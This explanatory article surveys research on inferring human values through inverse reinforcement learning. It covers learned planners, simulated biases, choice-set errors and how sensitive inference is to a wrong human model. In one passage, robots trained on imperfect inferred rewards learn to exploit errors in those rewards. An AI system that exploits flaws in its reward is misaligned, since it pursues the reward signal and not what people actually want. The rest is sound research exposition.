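The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids. At least half the squares were open, and seven had a positive or negative reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which reran the experiment with the original code, reports that the demonstrator started in the middle and could move in four directions or stay put. Moves went wrong 20 per cent of the time, each one reduced the reward by 0.01, and the discount factor γ was 0.95.

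Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators. Six always took the action that seemed best to them. One of these was optimal, and the other five each had a different one of the five biases, such as myopia or underconfidence. The remaining six were noisy versions of the first six. They chose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to their own, possibly biased, estimates of how good each action was.

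For each demonstrator, the learner received 8,000 policies from different mazes. Each policy covered every square, including those the demonstrator would never visit. The known-rewards method used 7,000 policies with their rewards to train the planner and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The near-optimal method received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent for its first step. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

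The researchers scored each set of inferred rewards by calculating the best plan for those rewards and measuring how much real reward it would collect, as a percentage of the maximum. Scores can be negative, and a plan based on random rewards would score about zero because it would run into good and bad squares equally often.

They compared their methods with the two usual assumptions, that the demonstrator is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. To make the comparison fair, they used VINs for these assumptions too, training them to imitate simulated demonstrators of the assumed kind. All four methods were therefore subject to error from the VIN, which only approximates planning. To measure the effect of this approximation, they also inferred rewards with an exact planner. This planner performs value iteration, with the maximum slightly smoothed so that gradient descent can be used, and assumes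 that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The table below shows the average score for the six noiseless demonstrators and for the six noisy ones, calculated from the individual scores in the paper's appendix.

| Method | Noiseless demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN, assume optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| VIN, assume Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
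| VIN, known-rewards method | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| VIN, near-optimal method | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| VIN, joint training without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assume near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

### What the learned planners gained

Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption, as the researchers had hoped, but most of the improvement came from coping with noise rather than learning biases. With the six noiseless demonstrators, assuming optimality worked as well as learning the planner, even though five of them were biased. Assuming optimality failed badly with some noisy demonstrators, scoring only 8.5 for the one whose sole flaw was noise.

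Someone who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy could assume Boltzmann rationality for the noisy ones and optimality for the rest. This approach would average 85.7, almost the same as the near-optimal method. The known-rewards method did better, but only because of the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5 for the naive one and 98.8 for the sophisticated one, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77.3 and 74.5. For the other ten demonstrators, the known-rewards method averaged 87.7 and the better of the two assumptions averaged 87.6.

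These two cases are good evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it. The weak results elsewhere may be partly due to the test. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An overconfident demonstrator and a cautious one usually head for the same square by different routes, so a learner can misinterpret the route and still score well. The exact planner, which didn't model any bias, scored between 96 and 99 for four of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, which left little room for improvement by a method that accounted for those biases. Myopia was the exception, at 87.5, presumably because a myopic demonstrator may never go to the best square.

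The near-optimal method scored higher than the known-rewards method for six of the twelve demonstrators. Shah had expected known rewards to help a great deal, because they provide direct evidence of how the demonstrator falls short. The researchers think the near-optimal method made up for the missing information by starting from a model of an optimal demonstrator. The known-rewards method didn't start from such a model, even though most of the demonstrators were close to optimal.

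The optimal start was essential. Without it, joint training scored 2.6, little better than random rewards. Adjusting the planner and the rewards in turn, instead of together, scored 85.0 with the optimal start and −3.9 without it. The impossibility result therefore mattered in practice, even with a shared planner, a network built for planning and 8,000 complete policies.

Starting from the assumption of optimality was not enough by itself either. Stopping the near-optimal method after its second step is the same as assuming optimality, which averaged 67.0. Joint training raised the average to 86.4, and nearly all of the improvement came from the noisy demonstrators.

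### Was the gain "dwarfed"?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using an approximate one. Their evidence is the result for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1, the known-rewards method 86.9, and the near-optimal method 88.5. The approximation therefore lowered the score by about 10 or 11 points. The 88.5 is from joint training, which is how the paper defines the near-optimal method. The main text instead gives 86.2, which the appendix lists as the score for adjusting the planner and rewards in turn.

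That loss is large, but not obviously larger than the gain. The known-rewards method beat the Boltzmann assumption by about 10 points on average and the optimality assumption by more than 22.

The optimal demonstrator is also unusually favourable to the exact planner, because the planner's assumption is true there. The exact planner kept its advantage with the noiseless biased demonstrators, whose behaviour was still close enough to optimal. Its average score fell to 48 with the noisy demonstrators. It scored 8.7 with the demonstrator that was optimal apart from noise, while the known-rewards method scored 91.4. Over all twelve demonstrators, the learned planners did much better than the exact one.

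A better argument for the researchers' conclusion is that an exact planner doesn't have to ignore noise. Shah told Filan that someone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality wouldn't need a VIN and would do better without one. The experiment didn't include an exact planner suited to the noisy demonstrators, but we can roughly estimate how one would have scored. Among the noiseless demonstrators, replacing the VIN with exact planning raised the score for assuming optimality by about 9 points. A similar improvement for the noisy ones would take the Boltzmann assumption from 85 to about 94, slightly above the known-rewards method. If so, assuming a simple model and planning exactly would work better than learning the planner, unless the designer didn't know how noisy people were.

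The paper's advice was to find a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what we know about human biases. The results support this advice more clearly than the word "dwarfed".

### Good predictions, useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also tested how well the learned planner and rewards together predicted the demonstrator's actions, which is how we usually judge a model of behaviour. They moved the walls in each maze, left the rewards in place, and measured how often the predictions were correct.

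Joint training without the optimal start recovered almost none of the real reward, but it was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators. The exact planner was the worst predictor for all twelve. The table shows the results for the optimal demonstrator.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly (%) | Reward recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4 | 2.6 |
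| Near-optimal method | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Known-rewards method | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Exact planner | 25.7 | 98.1 |

With five actions to choose from, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the exact planner was barely better than guessing. This is partly because a square often has several equally good actions. A planner that chooses the wrong one of these loses accuracy, but the mistake isn't evidence about its rewards. Ties can't explain, though, why the most accurate predictions in the table came with useless rewards.

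When the planner and the rewards can both change freely, higher rewards need not mark the squares that the demonstrator prefers. The network might put a low number on the demonstrator's favourite square and learn a planner that heads for low numbers. This planner and these rewards together predict behaviour well, but the rewards are useless with any other planner, including the perfect one that the researchers used for scoring. Joint training without the optimal start scored exactly 2.6 for every demonstrator, which suggests that the best plan for its inferred rewards did not depend on whose behaviour it had seen.

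The results would mislead a developer who tried several human models and kept the one with the most accurate predictions. Shah and colleagues could see the problem only because they had chosen the real rewards themselves. A developer working with human data could check each model's predictions but not the rewards it inferred.

Predictive accuracy can mislead even when nobody is inferring rewards. Tamar and colleagues trained several networks to imitate optimal routes and tested them on new 28-by-28 mazes. One network with no planning structure chose the wrong move 9 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the VIN. But the VIN reached the goal in 97 per cent of the mazes, and the other network in only 77 per cent. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN made its errors in less important parts of the route. The average error rate gives a harmless detour the same weight as a collision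 with a wall.

### How far the experiment reaches

Shah and colleagues describe the lack of human data as a core limitation. Simulation gave them as many demonstrations as they needed and the real rewards to check their results against. No real person could provide 8,000 complete policies, each covering every situation that might arise. The researchers note that their methods could work with ordinary records of behaviour instead, but they didn't test this.

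They also consider it a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias in every task. People use different rules of thumb in different areas of life, so a planner learned from someone's driving may be of little use for predicting how they manage money. The known-rewards method relies especially heavily on this assumption, because it learns the bias in one set of tasks and applies it in another. In the experiment, both sets consisted of the same kind of maze.

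The demonstrators also had an accurate map, and all their biases were in how they planned. Filan objected that many human biases are false beliefs about the world. Shah replied that a planner could first distort its accurate information about the world and then plan with the result. The overconfident demonstrator does this by overestimating its chance of moving as intended, but its distortion is the same in every maze. A real person might be wrong about one maze and right about the next, depending on what they had seen or heard, and a single shared planner would have trouble representing that.

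### Better planners, or no planner

Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as trainable planners improved. Their own value iteration network (VIN) performed only ten rounds of value iteration, which Shah told Filan he thought was too few for optimal planning. In a 14-by-14 grid, the corners are at least 12 steps from the middle, so a reward in a corner could have little or no influence on the network's initial plan from the middle.

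Later networks can plan much further ahead. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) adds connections that let information skip layers, and its network solved 98 per cent of 15-by-15 mazes in which the shortest route was 100 steps long. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) extends the approach to networks hundreds of times deeper than Shah's. Better planners should reduce the approximation error, but a freely trained planner could still use rewards as a private code, and a more flexible one might find more ways to do so.

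Schwarzer and colleagues avoided the problem by training a network to infer rewards directly from a policy, without learning a planner. They also used examples of behaviour with known rewards for training. On Shah's mazes, with 30 runs, their method matched or beat the known-rewards method for every demonstrator and came close to the maximum score. They suspect that the older method lost accuracy because it approximated the demonstrator and then worked backwards from that approximation. The behaviour in Shah's experiment evidently contained enough information to recover the rewards almost perfectly, given enough labelled examples.

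The method can even learn from behaviour that looks perverse. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to indicate a target, but it circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace. Standard imitation methods did worse than leaving the arm still. The direct method learned how the circling related to the target, and a robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 93 per cent of the distance to the target on average, compared with 96 per cent for a robot trained on the real rewards. In a harder task, the demonstrations were only gestures towards where an object should go. The robot learned to pick up the object and move it most of the way there, though no demonstration had shown this.

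The method needs a large set of labelled examples. The robot experiments normally used 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 labelled situations in each. With only 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the score fell from 93 to 50 per cent for reaching the target and from 78 to 2 per cent for moving the object. When the labels did not cover some situations a robot might get into, the inferred rewards sometimes had errors that the robot learned to exploit.

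The new demonstrations must also come from the same kind of demonstrator as the labelled ones. A network trained on an arm that points away from its target would place an ordinary robot's target on the wrong side of the table. Schwarzer and colleagues showed that known rewards can replace a theory of how people make decisions. They took the rewards from a simulator and say that getting them elsewhere is an open problem.

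### Models with fewer free parts

Other researchers have taken something like the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended. They assume what kind of planner a person has and learn a few numbers that describe it. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) provides a general framework for this, whose options include a neural planner like Shah's and planners with limited rationality and possibly biased beliefs.

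In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that people use a known search procedure but stop at different points. A chess player may want to win and know how to search for a good move, but run out of time or patience. The learner jointly infers a person's goal and how much they search. Unlike a Boltzmann model, this approach explains why someone takes the better of two exits when the route to it is obvious, and settles for the worse one when the route to the better exit is just as long but harder to find.

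Jacob and colleagues first tested the approach on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. Their model predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered almost exactly how far ahead each agent searched. They conclude that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, the model's estimate of what the agents wanted.

They then applied their model to real human data from chess games and from a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. The model predicted people's choices at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred amount of searching rose with players' skill. But we can learn little about inferring values from these results, because the researchers could assume that chess players want to win and that the speakers want to be understood.

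A bias can be hard to infer even when the rewards are known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who paid attention to only some of the things on the road. The learner knew what the drivers wanted and tried to infer what they tended to ignore. It did this more accurately for traffic cones, which do little damage when hit, than for parked cars, where a collision ends the trip. The simulated drivers noticed whatever mattered most to their plans, so even those with a tendency to overlook parked cars usually saw them. A bias that rarely affects behaviour leaves little evidence, though it could matter a great deal when it does.

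### An attempt with human data

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both people's rewards and how far ahead they plan. The data were recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people consider all future rewards, but Kim and colleagues assume that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number depends on the situation.

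The method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. A separate network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. In situations that were not in the training data, the method predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions, up from 55 per cent for the standard method. For the drivers, accuracy rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

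Some evidence suggests that the inferred foresight reflects real differences between people. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive showed a larger change in how far they looked ahead when there was a car in front of them. But the measure of this change was not very consistent when the researchers retrained the model, so the link needs confirming.

The better human model made little difference to the inferred values. The new rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's rewards for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Retraining the new method from a different random start gave correlations of 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the human model altered the rewards only slightly more than changing the random start did. This is partly because the network that estimates how far ahead people look in each situation is trained after the rewards are finished, so it can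 improve the predictions but can't affect the rewards. Kim and colleagues trained the two parts separately because this gave better predictions than training them together.

Imitation without any rewards predicted people's actions better still, with 69 per cent accuracy for the pedestrians and 79 per cent for the drivers. Inferring rewards was therefore a disadvantage for predicting what people will do. But the purpose of inferring rewards is to find out what people want, and Kim and colleagues tested that only by comparing the learned rewards with each other and with the participants' actions.

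## How far wrong do inferred values go when the human model is wrong?

When Kim and colleagues changed their model of how far ahead people plan, the inferred rewards barely changed. But a wrong human model can make an inferred reward several times too small, even when the learner predicts the person's choices perfectly.

Suppose a person can choose between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of θ after three steps. The person's discount factor is 0.5, so each step of delay halves what a reward is worth to them now. The early reward is worth 0.5, and the later one is worth 0.5³ × θ. If θ is 4, the later reward is also worth 0.5, so the person is indifferent and chooses each option half the time.

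A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can tell from the even split that the person finds the two options equally attractive. It solves

0.9 × 1 = 0.9³ × θ

and gets a θ of about 1.23 instead of 4. Watching the same choice a thousand more times would only make it more certain. If the learner could then get the person the larger reward immediately at a cost of 2, it would decline, although the person would come out ahead by 2.

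The error grows with the delay. Each extra step doubles the θ at which the person is indifferent, but raises the learner's estimate by only about 11 per cent. If the larger reward came ten steps after the smaller one, the person would be indifferent when θ was 1,024, and the learner would infer 2.87.

A wrong beta would have caused no error here, since an even split means equal value at any beta above zero. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of theoretical results, explains that this contrast is general: a wrong beta is guaranteed to leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but a wrong discount factor is not. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave simulated demonstrators a similar choice in small mazes, between a reward of 1 nearby and a reward of 3 farther away. The more short-sighted a demonstrator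 was than the learner assumed, the larger the error in the inferred reward.

### Eight biases from one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the effects of many different biases. They started from the Bellman update, the calculation that value iteration repeats to find out how much each state is worth:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))

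V(s) is the value of state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to s′, and r is the reward for that move. A rational person uses the equation as it stands. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Use a Boltzmann-weighted average instead | Noisy choice |
| The probabilities | Make likely outcomes seem even likelier, or less so | Illusion of control, or its opposite |
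| The probabilities | Make good outcomes seem likelier, or bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward | Shrink large gains and losses, and give losses a different weight | Prospect bias, which includes loss aversion |
| Adding r to future value | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| The discounting | Lower γ | Myopia |
| The discounting | Ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps | Myopia of a different kind |
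| The discounting | Discount hyperbolically | Steep preference for immediate rewards |

Each bias also has an adjustable strength. The study used only simulated people because real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, and an experimenter can't give someone exactly one. An experimenter also can't observe a real person's rewards. Asking people to report them wouldn't solve this, because interpreting the reports requires assumptions about the same biases.

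Chan and colleagues wanted to know how much a perfect human model could help, which Shah and colleagues' earlier experiment could not show. Their main experiment used 20 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each reward function. This avoided the approximation error that had lowered the performance of Shah and colleagues' neural networks by about ten points.

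The learner's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the real reward function. A learner that is certain of the right answer has a log loss of 0. One that gives all 64 reward functions equal probability has a log loss of about 4.16. Log loss has no upper limit, so a learner that is confident and wrong can do much worse than one that spreads its probability evenly.

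### Worse than not looking

Chan and colleagues first had the learner make the standard assumption that everyone is Boltzmann-rational, with a beta of 10. For people with systematic biases, the log loss was far higher than with the correct model. It could even be higher than the log loss of the prior, the learner's belief before seeing any behaviour, in which case the learner would have done better to ignore the person. The choice of model also affected the log loss much more than the person's bias did, as the differences between biases were comparatively small when the learner had the correct model.

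They explain this with a small icy grid that has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because they can't see the top one. A Boltzmann-rational person would go there only if the top reward was not much larger. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, so it rules out a much larger top reward, even though there may be one, and every further trip to the bottom makes it more confident.

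This finding looks much worse than Shah and colleagues' result, in which a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality still recovered about 80 per cent of the available reward. The scoring explains part of the difference, since log loss depends on the probability the learner gives to the exact reward function, not just on whether it finds the best square. The high beta probably contributed too, because a learner that believes people rarely make mistakes treats each mistake as strong evidence about what they want.

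### The right bias at the wrong strength

Nobody will have a perfect model of a real person's biases, so Chan and colleagues also tested models that were only roughly right. In one test, the learner's model included the simulated person's bias but at the wrong strength. In many cases, though not all, the learner still did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when its model had the wrong kind of myopia, treating someone with a low discount factor as someone who plans a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

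The discount example is similar. A learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.9 would infer a θ of 2.78, which is still well below 4 but more than twice the other estimate.

This is encouraging for the compromise that Shah and colleagues recommended, in which researchers specify the kind of bias and learn its strength from data. But researchers must first choose the right kind of bias, and in these tests they knew it because they had programmed it.

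### What a biased person gives away

Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, could make a simulated person more informative than a rational one when the learner had the correct model and 30 steps of behaviour. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. However, they chose the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

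A rational person takes the better option whether it is better by a little or a lot, so their choices don't show how much better it is. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the alternative is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, while a Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, depending on its value. With enough observations, a learner that has the correct beta can work out the value from this frequency.

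Systematic biases can also make values easier to infer. In another version of the icy grid, a rational person walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so only this person's route reveals its value.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A simulated driver tried to merge into the right-hand lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step and planned again. The learner was given the planning horizon and inferred which of four weights the driver put on speed. The table's second column gives the information gain, the amount by which the driver's behaviour reduced the log loss from its starting value of 1.386. The last two columns come from a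 second method, which inferred all the driver's reward weights instead of choosing among four possibilities.

| Planning horizon | Information gain | Similarity of inferred weights to real ones (maximum 1) | Reward from acting on inferred weights (optimal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the learner found out almost nothing about that weight. With a horizon of three or five steps, drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front and the others merged, so the learner could tell the two groups apart. The information gains fit this explanation closely. Behaviour that splits four equally likely possibilities into two and two gives a gain of 0.693, and a split into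 three and one gives 0.562.

With a horizon of seven steps, the second method got the weights badly wrong but still earned 86 per cent of the possible reward, presumably because the best way to merge hardly depends on the weight on speed. On a different road, the same error might reduce the reward much more. The method's search also started from the true weights, an advantage no real application would have.

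Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though they have not tried this with real people. This would help only if the robot had an accurate model of the short-sightedness. When they gave the learner the usual Boltzmann assumption in the driving simulator, its inferences were again very poor.

### Options the person never had

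A learner with a correct model of how people choose can also infer the wrong values if it is mistaken about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

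The choice set is the set of options a person chooses from. When someone compares two options on a screen, the learner knows the choice set, but when someone demonstrates a task, the learner has to guess what else they could have done. If the person does something the learner thought impossible, the learner can tell that its guess was wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that the learner can't detect this way.

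The researchers simulated people who had to cross a grid containing lava, and who always chose the best route in their choice set. The learner inferred how much the person disliked lava and how much they disliked taking a long time. The researchers then compared the route the learner would choose with the route it would have chosen if it had known the real choice set. The regret is how much less real reward the learner's route earned, and it is negative if the error happened to help. For comparison, reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

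| What the learner believed about the options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret | Usual effect on the learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out some real options | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Added options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Left out some and added others | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Added options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 | Too low |
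| Left out some and added others | No | 2.059 | Either |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the error usually wasn't large enough to change the learner's route. The errors were also harmless on average when the person had the best route available. Such a person takes that route whatever else is available, so a learner that wrongly assumes they had a longer list of options draws the same sound conclusions as if they had really chosen from that list. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the real one, the expected regret is exactly zero, because swapping the real set and the assumed set turns any loss into an equal gain.

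The errors in the last row caused about ten times as much regret as those in any other, and the worst case had a regret of 24.7. In one example, the simulated person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner didn't know about the rejected route and believed the person could have taken several others, all shorter and with less lava than the one they took. It concluded the person wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of the truth. This is like the sign flip in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, except that the learner correctly assumed the person was pursuing their own interests.

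The learner reaches this conclusion when the person's choice is the worst option on its list. If the list includes everything the person could have done, and at least two of those options differed in value, it must contain something worse than what they chose. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. This advice fails for the peanut shopper, who noticed only one pack, because adding the cheaper pack to the list is what misleads the robot.

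Freedman and colleagues chose most of the option sets at random, which they note is unrealistic. In one more realistic test, they had the simulated person consider only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think that a task should end at its goal. The learner treated the goal as one source of reward among others and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This single extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

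### Missing information and long plans

We can equally describe the shopper's problem as a lack of information. Steinhardt and Evans collected several examples of this kind in 2017. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner with no model of forgetting might infer that they enjoy resetting them.

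It can even be unclear whether a movement counts as a choice. If someone attacks a pilot in the cockpit and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in video has to either count the blow as an action or leave it out, and both options assume something about what the pilot was thinking.

Long-term plans create a different problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal, it may be right less often than the first model. A learner that chooses the more accurate model would then choose the one with the wrong values.

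One objection is that real behaviour contains more detail. For instance, the way a student studies might show that they are preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point out that a model closer to the underlying mechanism does not always predict better. At the time, the language models that predicted text best treated it as a sequence of words, although linguists believed that sentences have a tree structure.

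The records may also leave out the events that explain the recorded behaviour. A website might log a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the internship that followed. Many datasets contain short snapshots of many people instead of a long history of each one. If two people do different things on the same day, they may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan.

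Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and each day of delay lowers it by a tiny amount, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. The learner has to infer how much Alice values having the task done.

The first learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After watching her wait for six days, it was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort, and at that point it might have helped her to abandon something she cared about. When she finally did the work, it attributed her choices mostly to noise, and after nine days of data its estimate was roughly back where it had started. The second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice was a hyperbolic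 discounter, and it never became confident that she didn't care about the task.

### Misjudging how careful people are

Alice's first learner could revise its estimate of how noisy she was, but many learners use a fixed beta. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a wrong beta matters in Bayesian IRL, which gives a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. They simulated demonstrators with four betas, ranging from random to optimal behaviour. For each demonstrator, they ran the learner with each of the four betas as its assumption, and gave it 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

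With little data, the learner did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less careful than they were. With more data, this caution mattered less. Bajgar and colleagues concluded that slightly underestimating beta is safer than overestimating it, which agrees with earlier results from Ghosal and colleagues. A learner that overestimates beta gives too much weight to a single mistake.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the probability the learner gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it. This measures behaviour, and Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that a learner can predict behaviour well even when the rewards it infers are useless. That risk is smaller here because the planner is fixed, but the result doesn't directly measure how far the inferred rewards were from the real ones.

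In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the same beta that had generated the demonstrations. Its 90 per cent intervals then contained the real reward 90 per cent of the time. But those intervals account only for uncertainty from limited data, not for errors in the human model, so the learner in the discount example could report a very narrow interval around 1.23.

### Drivers who don't notice the ice

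Banerjee and colleagues found a case in which the wrong human model can't fit the behaviour perfectly, unlike in the discount example. They simulated a driver crossing a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Driving on ice carried no penalty in itself, but the car slipped sideways 40 per cent of the time and could hit something. The driver tended not to notice ice, so it drove over patches that an attentive driver would have avoided.

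The researchers fitted a standard IRL model to 100 of this driver's trips. To simplify the task, they gave the model the real rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting things. The model could fit a bonus for driving on ice, with a separate value for ice between cones, as well as the driver's noise and discount factor. It still reproduced the behaviour poorly. The real driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first and avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

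A bonus for ice is a poor way to model a driver who doesn't see it, because the bonus attracts the driver to the ice, whereas someone who overlooks ice drives over it only when it is on their way. A model that allowed for limited attention fitted the trips much better, as expected, since the researchers had used the same kind of model to generate them. They had also looked for a scenario where standard IRL would fail, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are, although they say that finding one was not difficult.

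A poor fit warns the developer that something is wrong with the model. But a developer could remove the warning by giving the reward function more freedom. With a separate reward for every action on every square, the model could match how often the driver takes each action in each place. It would then attribute all the driver's inattention to what the driver wants.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. Hong and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by recording ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a network to imitate these players, and the learner had to infer where the pad was from the network's play. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so where they came down was a poor guide to where they wanted to land.

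A learner that assumed near-perfect play made the largest errors. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the imitated human behaviour into the learner's model of the players, the errors steadily shrank. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the accuracy of the human model limits the size of the error. In this test, the players' goal was known because the game set it.

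## Do small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the values?

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a better one reliably leads to better inferences. Hong and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions, with the error in the inferred values at most proportional to the error in the human model. By contrast, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a standard human model can lead to very large errors if its discount factor is wrong by any amount. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of possible reward functions and measure error differently.

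### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues assume that researchers know everything about the reward function except a few numbers, called parameters. In a maze, for example, the only unknown might be θ, the reward at the goal. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. The error in the values is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the real ones, so if the learner infers a θ of 3 and the real θ is 4, the error is 1.

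The error in the human model is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If the person takes action a with probability π(a) and the model predicts π̃(a), then

KL divergence = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × log(π(a) / π̃(a))

The divergence is zero if the predictions are exactly right. If a person chooses each of two options half the time, a model that predicts 53 and 47 per cent has a divergence of about 0.002, and one that predicts 88 and 12 per cent has a divergence of 0.43. A model that gives an action zero probability has an infinite divergence if the person ever takes it.

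This formula covers a single situation and a single θ. The worst-case divergence is the formula's largest value across all situations and all θ. The weighted divergence uses only the real θ and averages over the situations the person gets into.

Hong and colleagues chose not to measure the error in the values by how badly a system would perform if it acted on them. A new environment can magnify a tiny disagreement between two reward functions, so they could not have proved any limit on the loss in performance without knowing where the system would operate.

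### An almost perfect model that gives the wrong answer

Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that for any data and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, even by the worst-case measure, but whose real parameters are far from the inferred ones. Each observed action is the one this person is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

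Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sets a dial between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 means that they want low settings, and a θ near 1 means that they want high ones. But if their θ is almost 0, they greatly overrate settings in a tiny range around 1, which makes them a billion times likelier to choose those settings than they would otherwise be. If the range is narrow enough, they still hardly ever choose a setting in it, so a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality describes them almost perfectly. Yet when the person sets the dial to exactly 1, a learner using that model infers a θ of about 1, while anyone who knew about the overrating would conclude that θ was almost 0.

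The general proof puts a sliver like this around every action in the data. As stated, the theorem guarantees a squared error above half the largest possible value. That can't hold when the learner's estimate is in the middle of the range, because no parameter is far enough away, but the construction does guarantee about a quarter of the largest possible value.

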